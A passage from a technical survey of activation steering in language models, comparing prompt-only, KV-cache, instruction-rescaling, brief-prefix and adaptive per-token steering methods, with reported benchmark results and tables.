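| First and last (p1+s1) | 0.67 (0.79) | 0.91 (1.12) | 1.10 (1.24) |
| First two and last two (p2+s2) | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |
| First four and last four (p4+s4) | 0.69 (0.85) | 0.89 (1.09) | 1.13 (1.30) |

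Editing the whole prompt expressed the concept more strongly than full-sequence steering in all three models, so a concept can pervade an answer even if only the prompt is edited. But it gave the lowest overall scores, or tied for the lowest. Bao and colleagues suggest that this edit draws attention to the concept and away from the instruction. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that models could tolerate only low strengths when every prompt token received the vector.

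Edits at the end of the prompt expressed the concept better than edits at the start in all nine comparisons, which covered two, four and eight tokens in each model. They also scored higher overall in seven of the nine, and both exceptions were in Gemma-2-9B. Later tokens attend only weakly to most of the first tokens, so edits there have little influence on the answer. The exception is the very first token, which models often attend to heavily whatever the text. Edits at the end come immediately before the answer and affect it strongly. Bao and colleagues think this helps to express the concept but interferes more with the answer, and that dividing the edits between the start and end of the prompt combines strong steering with good text.

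In Gemma, all four p2+s2 tokens belong to the chat template rather than the user's question. The first two are the beginning-of-sequence marker and the marker that opens the turn, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break. Template tokens were among the positions that mattered most in Loos and Eberle's results. Steering changes the activations at the question's tokens only through their attention to the two edited tokens before them.

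These prompts were very short, averaging 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up between a fifth and a third of them.

In a larger test, with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen, p2+s2 still beat full-sequence steering, but by only about half as much as before. Its scores for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen were 0.76, 0.86 and 1.05, against 0.74, 0.82 and 0.92 for full-sequence steering. A second training objective, which rewards the model for preferring an answer with the concept to one without it, raised the prompt-only scores to 0.80, 0.91 and 1.10. Asking for the concept in words scored 0.70, 1.08 and 1.06, which beat every vector in Gemma-2-9B. The ten concepts on which prompt-only steering did worst in Gemma-2-2B all concerned code or mathematics, such as end-of-comment markers.

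### Why a full-sequence vector does not simply transfer

A full-sequence vector directly changes the residual stream at every position that produces a prediction. After the first answer token, a prompt-only vector can affect predictions only through attention to the prompt. There is no reason to expect the same direction to work best in both cases, and training produced different ones. Bao and colleagues found that the prompt-only and full-sequence vectors for a given concept had cosine similarities between 0 and 0.25, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Vectors trained for the same positions with different objectives were much closer, with similarities above 0.5. The prompt-only vectors were also longer, with norms of 10 to 40, while most full-sequence vectors had norms below 10.

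A case study of attention in Gemma-2-2B also supports steering only the prompt. Bao and colleagues steered the model towards references to dates and publication details, asked it "How can I make a cake?", and examined attention in the first layer above the edit. With prompt-only steering, the attention patterns stayed close to the unsteered model's, and on most heads the end of the prompt attended more strongly to the words of the question. With full-sequence steering, three of the eight heads almost stopped attending to the question and attended mainly to the beginning-of-sequence marker.

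A likely reason is the effect on queries that Torop and colleagues derived, which here seems to have moved attention towards the marker at the start. This example covers only one concept, one question and one layer, so it illustrates how full-sequence steering can harm an answer but not how often it does.

None of this is a direct test, which would apply a full-sequence vector to the four prompt tokens and retune its strength. Zhu and Zhu report that existing steering directions often keep much of their effect over a short span starting at the final prompt token, so the mismatch may matter less there than at the start of the prompt.

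### Accuracy and resistance to contrary instructions

Bao and colleagues tested the vectors for 50 concepts on tinyGSM8K, a reduced set of school arithmetic problems. They also tested how easily an instruction could cancel the steering, by having a model rewrite ordinary requests to rule out the concept. One such request asked for places to visit in November without any reference to night-time.

The table shows the percentage of arithmetic problems solved, with the overall steering score under these contrary instructions in brackets. All vectors were trained with the basic language-modelling objective to make the example answers more probable.

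| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Written request | 61.0 (0.10) | 88.6 (0.08) | 93.4 (0.13) |
| Full sequence | 10.7 (0.59) | 8.6 (0.79) | 6.6 (0.91) |
| Full sequence, 80% strength | 16.7 (0.30) | 32.4 (0.33) | 32.7 (0.67) |
| Full sequence, 50% strength | 33.6 (0.10) | 75.2 (0.12) | 82.0 (0.15) |
| Prompt only (p2+s2) | 50.5 (0.43) | 68.4 (0.58) | 78.2 (0.71) |

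At full strength, full-sequence steering reduced the models' arithmetic scores almost to zero, while prompt-only steering lowered them by 19 to 29 points. Some of the lost points do not reflect lost ability. Qwen, when steered with a vector for programming concepts, answered one question about a food order with a correct Python program that never stated the total, and Bao and colleagues counted this as wrong.

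The comparison is fair only if both methods make the model express the concept equally well, and in the Gemma models they did not. The problems came with five worked examples, which brought the prompts to about 1,000 tokens. In the answers, the concept score was 0.33 for prompt-only steering and 1.18 for full-sequence steering in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.51 and 0.96 in Gemma-2-9B. Prompt-only steering did less harm in these models partly because its effect was weaker overall. The paper's best evidence for steering only the prompt comes from Qwen, where the concept scores were almost identical at 1.02, yet the model solved 78.2 percent of the problems with prompt-only steering and 6.6 percent with full-sequence steering.

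The same scores show that the method is weaker in long prompts. Overall steering scores fell to 0.36 and 0.49 in the two Gemma models, below the 0.66 and 0.64 of full-sequence steering. Four edited tokens compete for attention with far more tokens in a thousand-token prompt than in a twenty-token one. Qwen kept a score of 1.04, against 0.75 for full-sequence steering. Bao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater size and ability, but it was also the only model from its family in the test, so its size may not be the reason.

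Contrary instructions also weakened prompt-only steering more than full-sequence steering at full strength. The p2+s2 edit leaves the words that forbid the concept unchanged, and every answer token can attend to them. Full-sequence steering alters those words and continues throughout the answer. Prompt-only steering was still far more robust than a written request, which contrary instructions cancelled almost completely.

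At 80 percent strength, full-sequence steering did worse than prompt-only steering on both measures in all three models. At 50 percent, it did better than prompt-only steering in the two larger models, solving more arithmetic problems and scoring higher on tinyMMLU, a reduced version of MMLU (71.4 percent against 55.4 in Gemma-2-9B, and 62.7 against 58.4 in Qwen). Much of the damage therefore came from the strength of the edit as well as its position. Half-strength steering had almost no effect when instructions contradicted it, but Bao and colleagues give no scores for it on ordinary requests. It might suit someone who does not expect users to resist the steering.

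### Adding vectors to the stored keys and values

Adding a vector to the residual stream changes the key-value cache only indirectly. Belitsky and colleagues change its entries directly with a method called KV Cache Steering, which they used mainly to get small models to reason step by step.

The vectors come from pairs of prompts that contain the same solved examples. One prompt shows the reasoning behind each solution, and the other shows only the final answers. The method records the final token's keys and values at every layer and averages the differences between the two prompts over many pairs. It adds these averages to one token's cache entries after prefill, with separate strengths for keys and values. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, the best strengths were 0.3 for keys and 6 for values.

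An edit to the residual stream passes through every layer above it, and each layer may amplify or distort it. Belitsky and colleagues add to all layers at once, but the additions cannot build up at the edited token because the model has already finished processing it. They also come after normalization, so normalization does not cap them as it caps a residual-stream edit. If the attention weights stay fixed, doubling the addition to the values doubles what later tokens receive from it in that layer.

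Cache steering clearly changed how the models answered. With it, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 297 tokens on average, compared with 156 without steering and 175 when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". The effect on accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Across six models and four reasoning benchmarks, cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of 24 comparisons, by at most five points. It beat steering applied at every generated token in 19 of 24, but beat the "Let's think step by step" prompt in only 13. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, it changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points in either direction.

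Results were better in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Cache steering raised accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 66.2 to 73.6 percent, while asking the model to think step by step lowered it to 62.7. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, each method raised accuracy from 40.4 to 45.0 percent, and using both raised it to 48.0.

Belitsky and colleagues also made vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested them on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. For numbered steps, causal chains and analogies, 90 to 95 percent of the answers followed the intended form. The rate fell to 35 percent for answers that state a strategy and then carry it out, and to 15 percent for a rarer format with labelled premises and inferences. Many of the strategy answers got stuck repeating the word "Strategy".

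Cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unsteered model, while steering every generated token took about 15. The delay more likely comes from the software that interrupts the model at each step than from the extra arithmetic. Bao and colleagues calculate that adding the steering vector increases the arithmetic by less than a ten-thousandth of a percent.

Bao and colleagues tried cache steering on AxBench concepts in Qwen2.5-32B and obtained an overall score of 0.18, compared with 0.92 for full-sequence steering. But the two methods differed in more than where they steered. The full-sequence vectors were trained on each concept, while the cache vectors were simple averages. Bao and colleagues also reused the strengths from the original experiments, which added nothing to the keys, without tuning them for this task. The result suggests that averaged differences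 in the cache are too crude for specific topics. The same is true of averaged differences in the residual stream, which scored only about 0.3 in the Gemma models.

Other methods vary what goes into the cache. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) adds contrastive vectors to the stored values once, when it builds the cache. *Memory Inception* (2026) adds keys and values derived from a text, which later tokens can attend to as if the text itself were present.

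### Rescaling what the prompt already contains

Sometimes the prompt already contains the right instruction, but the model follows a different one. For example, a system message may require answers in English while the user asks for French. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses such conflicts with V-Steer, which rescales stored values in selected attention heads instead of adding a vector. It multiplies the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the conflicting user instruction by 0.25.

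A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so multiplying a token's value by m has the same effect as multiplying its attention weight by m. Suppose the system instruction has a weight of 0.1 in some head and the user's instruction has 0.4. Multiplying their values by 3.5 and 0.25 respectively makes them contribute as if their weights were 0.35 and 0.10. The other tokens contribute the same as before, whereas changing the keys would also shift their weights.

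V-Steer uses a single pass over the prompt to choose which attention heads to edit. For each head, it estimates how much the values of each instruction add to the score of the predicted first answer token. It then edits only the heads in which the user's instruction adds more than the system's. Editing every head enforced the system instruction slightly better in Llama 3.1 8B, but it made repetitive, broken answers 14 times as common, though still rare at 0.29 percent.

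A steering vector adds a new direction to the model and affects every head in the layers above. V-Steer can only strengthen or weaken content that is already in the prompt, so it cannot produce a tone or topic that no instruction mentions. It also cannot change what other prompt tokens have already picked up. If the final prompt token picked up the request for French during prefill, its stored values still carry some of that request unless that token is in a rescaled span.

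Zeng and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on conflicts of this kind. Without steering, the models followed the system message in 4 to 18 percent of cases. Adding a sentence that stressed the system's constraint raised this to at most 32 percent, while V-Steer raised it to between 70 and 92 percent. In Llama 3.1 8B, directly reweighting attention reached 58 to 79 percent but made generation 2.4 times slower, while V-Steer slowed it by about 1 percent. On a broader benchmark that includes conversation history and tool outputs, V-Steer combined with a written statement of the hierarchy scored slightly higher than a retraining method in three of four models.

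These results depend on knowing which parts of the prompt conflict. Zeng and colleagues also tried treating the entire system message and the entire user message as the two spans. This resolved conflicts almost as well in most settings, but it weakens the user's question along with any bad instruction, and Llama's score on MMLU fell from 66.1 to 57.6 percent. Multiplying the user's values by 0.75 instead of 0.25 limited the loss to about two points, but the model then obeyed the system message in 61 percent of conflicts, down from 83 percent.

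V-Steer can also hurt performance when the system and user messages agree. In that setting, Llama's average score fell only from 55.6 to 53.6, but its scores on the two safety tasks fell by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

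## The case for a brief edit where the answer begins

An edit at the final prompt token directly changes the prediction of the first answer token and remains in the KV cache for the rest of the answer. Edits at earlier prompt tokens don't directly change that prediction, and an edit to a generated token comes after the answer has started. Some researchers therefore recommend steering at the final prompt token, perhaps continuing for a few tokens, and then stopping.

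Zhu and Zhu call this Prefix Steering. With a span of one, it edits only the final prompt token. With a span of five, it also edits the first four generated tokens. A one-token edit happens entirely during prefill, so the compute it requires doesn't grow with the length of the text. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* notes the same advantage for the Prompt-Only Steering Vector.

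The idea came from a comparison with prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* reports that existing steering methods consistently do worse than prompting, even on simple instructions. A written instruction affects the model only by being in the context, so Zhu and Zhu asked whether editing one existing token could have the same effect as adding a prompt token.

### One edited token in place of an added one

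The theorem concerns a single attention head and a single later token that attends to the prompt. It compares adding a token p to the end of the prompt, which gives the head one more value to average, with editing the existing last token, t, without adding one.

Let aₜ and aₚ be the unnormalized attention weights of the two tokens, and vₜ and vₚ their values. The head's output is the same in both cases if the edited token has

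weight aₜ + aₚ and value (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

Suppose the existing token has weight 1 and value 0, and the added token would have weight 3 and value 4. To match the two tokens together, the edited token must have weight 4 and value 3. It then contributes 4 × 3 = 12 to the weighted sum of values and 4 to the sum of weights, as the pair would. If the rest of the prompt has a total weight of 6 and an average value of 2, the head outputs 24/10 = 2.4 with either the added token or the edit. With neither, it would output 12/7, or about 1.7.

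A single vector has to produce both changes. Moving the existing token's activation three quarters of the way towards the added token's activation changes its value from 0 to 3. This also changes its key, but usually not by the amount needed to raise its weight to 4. Zhu and Zhu therefore add a multiple of a second direction, which changes the key without changing the value, and choose the multiple that brings the weight to exactly 4. Many directions leave the value unchanged, because a head's values have far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. The theorem needs only one that also affects the attention score for the query in question.

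The proof leaves out normalization and position encodings, covers only one head in one layer, and treats the query and all the other tokens' activations as fixed. In a real model, the edit changes those activations in every layer above, so matching one head's output does not make a steered model equivalent to a prompted one, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that it does.

### Why the match is hard to keep

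Each answer token has its own query, and the vector matches the added token exactly for only some of those queries. A match for one query carries over to another if the ratio between the weights of the added and existing tokens stays the same (3 in the example) and so does the factor by which the edit multiplies the existing token's weight (4 in the example).

Suppose the next answer token would give the added token a weight of 1 instead of 3, and nothing else changes. With the added token in place, the head outputs (4 + 12)/8 = 2. The edited token still has weight 4 and value 3, so steering still gives 2.4. The vector's effect is now too strong, because it imitates an instruction that this answer token would have given little weight.

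Each of the two conditions rules out changes to the query along one direction. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, the query can still change in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match. If it does change along a ruled-out direction, the error grows at most in proportion to the size of that change.

Adding the same vector at more positions may imitate a prompt less reliably, because each additional token can add a constraint. For one vector applied at k tokens to imitate m added tokens, the relative weights of all those tokens must stay fixed, which can rule out up to m + k directions. Imitating a 40-token instruction by editing 40 tokens could rule out 80 of the 128 directions.

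Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The number of free dimensions fell as they added prompt tokens or steered tokens. The error in the head's output was close to zero when the query stayed within the free dimensions, and it rose as the query moved away from them. Longer prompts and longer steered spans generally gave larger errors. They used the model's real attention computation, including the normalization and position encodings that the proof leaves out.

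A layer has many heads, and the same vector must work for all of them. The paper constructs a case with two heads in which this is impossible. The first head takes its value from one coordinate of the activation and its key from another, and the second head does the reverse. Pushing the value down in one head therefore lowers the token's attention weight in the other. Adding a prompt token takes both outputs to −0.42, but no edit to the existing token can take both below −0.28. Real heads have more dimensions, and their errors can cancel when the layer combines their outputs, so an edit that matches the added token may still exist, but the single-head theorem doesn't guarantee it.

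The theorem's vector also depends on the prompt, context and query, which makes it impractical for everyday steering. The behavioural experiments use an ordinary difference of means instead. In OLMo 3 7B, this vector had a positive cosine similarity to one fitted to reproduce the effect of a safety instruction across all heads, which Zhu and Zhu describe as partial alignment. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try a brief edit, but experiments are needed to show whether one works.

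### Trading positions for strength

If an edit covers fewer tokens, it presumably has to be stronger at each. Zhu and Zhu derive how much stronger. Suppose steering a set of tokens at strength α is to be replaced by steering one of them at strength β. The later token receives the same total addition to its values if

β = α × (total attention weight on the set) / (attention weight on the chosen token)

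If the steered tokens have a total attention weight of 0.40 and receive the vector at strength 1, a single token with weight 0.05 would need a strength of 8 to match their combined effect, while one with weight 0.25 would need only 1.6. Steering a single token is therefore much easier if later tokens attend to it heavily.

The rule is exact only if the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged. Otherwise the two outputs differ by an amount that depends on how far the vector shifts attention scores. Part of the bound on this difference grows with the sum of the squares of the two strengths, and that part is about 18 times as large for the token that needs a strength of 8 as for the one that needs 1.6. A token that later tokens barely attend to is therefore a poor substitute, because it needs a larger strength and that strength raises the bound on the difference.

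The rule ignores normalization, so it underestimates the edit such a token needs. Suppose the vector is at right angles to the activations and, at the original strength, a tenth as long. Under the rule, the edit at the token with weight 0.05 should be 0.8 times as long as the activation there. Because normalization shrinks the edit, it actually needs to be about 1.3 times as long. If the original edit were twice as strong, no edit at that token would be enough, because a normalized activation has a fixed length and 5 percent of it is less than the other tokens were delivering together.

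The required strength also varies between heads and between answer tokens, since each distributes its attention differently. Full steering edits another token at every step, so the total effect that a brief edit must replace can grow as the answer gets longer. If attention were spread evenly over 128 steered tokens, an edit to only one of them would need 128 times the original strength to match their combined effect.

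Zhu and Zhu used 100 harmful requests to compare steering 128 tokens at a strength of 0.1 with steering one token at several strengths. Of the strengths they tried, the one given by the rule brought the two methods' head outputs closest together on average. They did not use that strength in the behavioural tests because an edit that reproduces the effect of full steering may also reproduce its damage.

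The final prompt token seems able to tolerate strong edits. Given the limits Gao and colleagues measured, the rule implies that editing this token alone could replace steering the whole set without exceeding the token's limit, if the token received at least 6 percent of the set's attention in Gemma or 4 percent in Llama 2. These percentages are only a rough guide, because full-sequence steering also changes the queries of the answer tokens, which a one-token edit cannot do directly.

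### Prefix Steering against full steering

The main experiments covered four models (Qwen3 1.7B and 14B, and OLMo 3 7B and 32B) and five tasks. Three tasks required the model to respond safely to harmful requests, positively to negative text, or politely to impolite text. The other two required a particular format for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Zhu and Zhu used a judge model to check whether each answer showed the target behaviour. They measured damage by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and on the mathematics problems for the other two.

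They tested two ways of applying the vector, ordinary addition and COAST, which rotates the activation to a chosen angle from the steering direction and keeps its length the same, while limiting changes to unrelated features. For each, they tried nine layers and four or five strengths on 50 examples. They chose the setting with the most target behaviour among those that kept at least 80 percent of the unsteered model's accuracy. Full steering and Prefix Steering used the same layer.

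The effect of duration is clearest in OLMo 3 7B. When Zhu and Zhu steered it to refuse harmful requests, a short span kept most of the safety gain from full steering and preserved more of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Lengthening the span made the model a little safer but reduced its accuracy further. In one example, a user asked how to synthesize a dangerous opioid. After an edit to only the final prompt token, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse in full.

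Varying the strength led to the same conclusion. A stronger edit partly made up for a shorter span. At a similar level of safety, one-token and five-token steering both left the model more accurate than full steering. Strengthening full steering added little safety and substantially reduced accuracy.

Across the other models and tasks, steering a short span often kept much of the target behaviour and usually did less damage than full steering, though full steering sometimes produced more of the behaviour. Steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one, with some loss of accuracy. Full steering can still be the better choice when the behaviour matters far more than accuracy, as it might for a strict safety filter.

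These comparisons largely meet the standard of tuning each choice of tokens separately, but the search was coarse. For ordinary addition, the four strengths were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the activations. The best strength for full steering could easily lie between 0.1 and 1, a range the search did not test. The same is true of Prefix Steering, but an edit repeated at every token probably has a narrower useful range, so the gaps may have hurt full steering more. With only 50 tuning examples, chance could also have affected which setting scored best.

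The choice of behaviours also matters, because a refusal or a polite reply tends to continue once it has begun, and many models already lean towards both. Scalena and colleagues similarly found that steering only the first step worked for safe and formal answers but not for a change of language. None of the five tasks requires the model to depart so far from its usual behaviour and keep it up word by word.

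### Fading the edit out instead of stopping

Steering can be reduced gradually instead of stopped suddenly. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tested schedules in which the strength falls linearly or exponentially over the course of the answer. The exponential schedule fell to 37 percent of the original strength after 128 tokens and to about 2 percent after 512.

Two further methods recompute the steering strength at each step. Scalena and colleagues' method measures how much steering would change the next token's probabilities and steers weakly when the change would be small, which requires extra passes through the model. ACT uses a probe to estimate how strongly the current activation already shows the target concept, and steers less when the estimate is high.

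Several of these schedules produced more of the target behaviour than Prefix Steering on some tasks, but none consistently improved both behaviour and accuracy. Scalena and colleagues' adaptive method tends to steer mostly early in the answer, which may be why a simple cutoff can perform comparably.

### A format that appears after the reasoning

The two formatting tasks are a harder test of how long the effect of a brief edit can last than refusal, which is visible from the first word. The model solves a competition-style mathematics problem, with up to 4,096 tokens for its answer, and has to finish with a line in the right form. In one task, this line reads "The answer is" followed by the answer in a LaTeX box, the usual way to mark a final result in mathematical datasets. In the other, the answer has to be in plain text.

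To make each vector, Zhu and Zhu ran 50 problems with and without the format instruction at the end and took the difference in activations at the final prompt token. They used another 50 problems for tuning and 400 for the test. The judge accepted an answer only if the required line came last.

Steering a short span still influenced the final line, even though the model wrote the reasoning in between without further steering. The edit may give the final prompt token some of the information it would have held after reading a real instruction, which the model then retrieves when it reaches the end. Alternatively, the edit may change the opening of the answer, and that text then leads to the required format. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

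The formatting tasks also show when prompting works better than steering. Prompting did well on boxed answers but was weaker on plain ones, where steering controlled the format better. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to give a plain answer has to overcome that habit. Prompting also did well on sentiment and politeness, while steering was stronger on safety. However, the instructions were very short. The one for politeness was just "Respond politely and respectfully." A longer instruction, or one with examples, might have narrowed the gap on safety and plain answers.

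### Triggering step-by-step reasoning

The tasks so far concern style or content. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a brief edit to make models work through problems they would otherwise answer at once. They prompted the models to give the answer directly, without explanations, so the edit had to override that instruction.

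The researchers looked for the right direction with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. On 1,000 arithmetic problems, they compared the features at the first generation step under the direct prompt and under a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then steered the features that differed most, one by one, to see which had the desired effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a single feature at layer 19 was enough to produce it.

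At the first generation step, the edit changes the final prompt token's activation, which predicts the first answer token. After that, the model runs unmodified. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Features edited | Direct prompt | Direct prompt with one edit | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 24.5 (17) | 73.3 (83) | 79.3 (234) |
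| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 46.7 (12) | 88.8 (53) | 96.1 (268) |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 5 | 7.9 (14) | 60.6 (357) | 59.7 (400) |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 | 34.5 (32) | 60.0 (141) | 61.1 (421) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 8.4 (6) | 74.0 (243) | 78.1 (193) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 18.2 (5) | 70.9 (101) | 92.7 (181) |

The edit raised accuracy by 25 to 66 points. In four of the six models, the resulting accuracy was within about six points of that from the step-by-step prompt, or slightly above it, and in most models the answers were much shorter. Steering random features in Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 26.1 percent accuracy over ten runs, so the gain depends on the direction, not just on disturbing the model. A plain difference of means between the two prompts, applied at the same step, was much less effective.

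These gains are far larger than those of Belitsky and colleagues, whose cache edits barely changed accuracy on GSM8K. This is most likely because a model told not to explain itself has much more to gain from reasoning than one that already writes out its steps. When He and colleagues added their edit to the step-by-step prompt, accuracy rose by about five points in two models and changed by less than two points in the others.

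The effect was also smaller on other tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, the edit raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 50.8 to 61.6 percent, while the step-by-step prompt raised it to 77.2 percent. On GPQA Diamond, the edit barely changed the model's score, and the step-by-step prompt lowered it.

He and colleagues interpret the feature as a switch that starts reasoning but does not improve it. When the model reasons by itself, the feature is most active early in the answer and then fades. Across 200 problems, it was more active with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one, though the correlation was weak (0.14). Its activity had almost no correlation with whether the answer was correct.

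### Delaying the edit

If the feature starts the reasoning, the timing of the edit should matter. He and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by steering a single generation step and moving that step later. With one feature, the benefit dropped sharply after the first step, and accuracy soon approached that of the unsteered model. With ten features, the effect weakened more gradually as the delay grew, and the answers were longer.

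The probabilities of the first token help explain the drop. In the paper's example, the most likely first tokens without steering included a dollar sign and the numbers 16 and 12, so the model was about to state an amount. With the edit, the most likely token was "Let", which often opens a worked solution. If the edit comes one step later, the model has already written the dollar sign or the number, so the edit has to interrupt an answer instead of starting a solution.

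This makes the experiment good evidence for acting at the final prompt token when the first word determines the course of the answer. It is weaker evidence about longer answers, because some of the direct answers were only about three tokens long, which left a late edit little or no text to influence. In the formatting tasks of Zhu and Zhu, the model can write hundreds of tokens before it has to choose between a box and plain text. Delaying the edit step by step in those tasks would show whether the start of the answer matters in itself or only because short answers are decided early.

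## The case for choosing tokens during generation

All the choices so far pick the tokens before the model has written anything. Some researchers think this is too early, because nobody can know beforehand which tokens will already show the intended behaviour. When a model steered towards sadness writes a paragraph, for example, some tokens already sound sad and others do not. Editing a token that already sounds sad gains little and still disturbs its activation. These researchers therefore decide at each step whether to steer. *GAPS* (2026) describes such methods as multiplying the steering vector at each token by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation.

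### Steering tokens at random

A rule that ignores the text gives a baseline. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, steered each token with a fixed probability. They steered two models to continue toxic web text less toxically, or neutral half-sentences in a fearful or sad way, and scored the results with classifiers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Fear and sadness required more tokens, with about 70 percent giving over 75 percent of the full effect.

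These figures probably understate what sparse steering can do, because the researchers used the strength that worked best for steering every token. When they tuned the strength separately, the best value rose as the share of steered tokens fell, much as Zhu and Zhu would predict.

The same paper tested a block rule, which decides at random, once per answer, whether to steer the opening tokens or none. At most of the probabilities tested, many answers got no steering, which makes the rule look weak. The fairest comparison is the setting that steered nine answers in ten. In that setting, steering the first 32 tokens in Gemma 2 2B lowered toxicity by 0.23 and raised fear by 0.07, on scales from 0 to 1. Steering a similar number of tokens at random lowered toxicity by 0.19 and raised fear by 0.06. The differences are only about one standard deviation, but they suggest that steering the opening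 works at least as well as steering random tokens.

### A fixed budget, spent on the least aligned tokens

In a later paper, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compared rules for choosing tokens while holding the number of steered tokens constant. The edit at token t is

h + mαv

where m is 1 if the rule steers the token and 0 if it does not. The budget p is the expected share of tokens with m = 1. All rules use the same vector, layer, strength and decoding settings, so they differ only in which tokens they pick.

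Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) is the simpler of the paper's two rules. It measures a token's alignment by the dot product of its activation with a unit vector that points towards the desired behaviour, and steers the token if the result is at or below a threshold. Suppose five tokens have alignments of 12, 3, 9, −1 and 7, and the budget is 40 percent of tokens. A threshold of 5 then steers the tokens at 3 and −1. During generation, later tokens do not exist yet when the rule is applied to a token, so the researchers set the threshold beforehand, on separate prompts, to steer the intended share of tokens.

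CFP uses only the current token, so it treats a single neutral word in a sad sentence the same as a neutral word in a passage that has stopped being sad.

### Keeping track of drift

The other rule, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a memory. It first converts the alignment to a standardized score ŝ, which is 0 at the average of the calibration text and 1 at one standard deviation above it. It then takes these steps at every token:

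1. Subtract the score from a target of 0.75. The result, e, is the shortfall.
2. Update the running shortfall ē to 0.8 times its previous value plus 0.2 times e. This averages over roughly the last five tokens.
3. Compute p₀ + e + 0.2ē, and cut the result off at 0 and 1. This is the chance of steering the token.
4. Steer or not, at random, with that chance.

The constants are the paper's defaults, except p₀, which the researchers adjust until the rule uses the intended budget. The run below uses invented alignments and p₀ = −0.4, which is roughly the value for a half budget if the text has the same average alignment as the calibration text.

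| Token | Alignment ŝ | Shortfall e | Running shortfall ē | Chance of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

The chance jumps when the text drifts at token 2 and rises slowly while the drift lasts. At token 6 it is 0.19, compared with 0.12 if the same token had followed text with no shortfall. The current token matters far more than the memory. With these constants, a lasting shortfall gets only about 17 percent more weight than one of the same size that changes sign at every token.

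CLABS reads each activation at the layer it edits, just before the edit. By the rule of reach, earlier edits at that layer cannot change this reading through the KV cache, so CLABS responds to earlier steering only after that steering has changed the generated text.

A rule that reacts to its own effects can overshoot and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that CLABS is stable under a linear model of the response, in which the next token's alignment is

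φ × (current alignment) + a constant + g × m + noise

Here φ, between 0 and 1, measures how much alignment carries over from one token to the next, and g is the boost from steering. With the default constants, the stability condition reduces to g ≤ φ. When this holds, the average shortfall settles at a fixed value, usually not zero, and the variance of the shortfall stays bounded.

The proof also assumes that the chance of steering never reaches the cut-offs at 0 and 1, but it does at two of the seven tokens above and probably does so often. If ŝ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, at most about 38 percent of tokens fall between the cut-offs. The paper presents the result as a certificate for the linear model, not a guarantee for real text, so the case for the rule rests on the experiments.

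### Results at equal budgets

The experiments steered the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B at layer 16 towards less toxicity, more fear or more sadness. The comparison methods included choosing tokens at random and steering where the model is uncertain about the next token.

The idea of intervening where the model is uncertain comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They used a second, trained model to adjust the first model's output probabilities instead of editing its activations. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible. Intervening at high-entropy tokens worked better than intervening at random tokens or only at the start, and the best results usually came from intervening at 20 to 80 percent of tokens.

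Eshraghi and colleagues borrowed only the entropy signal, which is less useful for steering because the entropy of a prediction is unknown until the model has finished the pass. By then it is too late to edit a middle layer, so the rule has to use the entropy from the previous step. It therefore steers just after an uncertain choice instead of during it.

CFP and CLABS produced the largest shifts in behaviour of all the budgeted rules, in both models and for all three targets. At the smallest budgets, they achieved two to three times the shift of the random and uncertainty rules, and CLABS did best. CLABS achieved 89 to 92 percent of the full effect on the emotion targets by steering about half the tokens. The rules produced similar shifts at large budgets, where they steer mostly the same tokens.

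To measure side effects, the researchers applied the toxicity vector while the models answered 200 ordinary instructions. The table gives perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder for a language model to predict, and the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to the unsteered ones.

| Tokens that receive the vector | Perplexity, Gemma | Preferred, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Preferred, Llama |
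|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | 21.4 | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2 | 36.9 | 43.1 |
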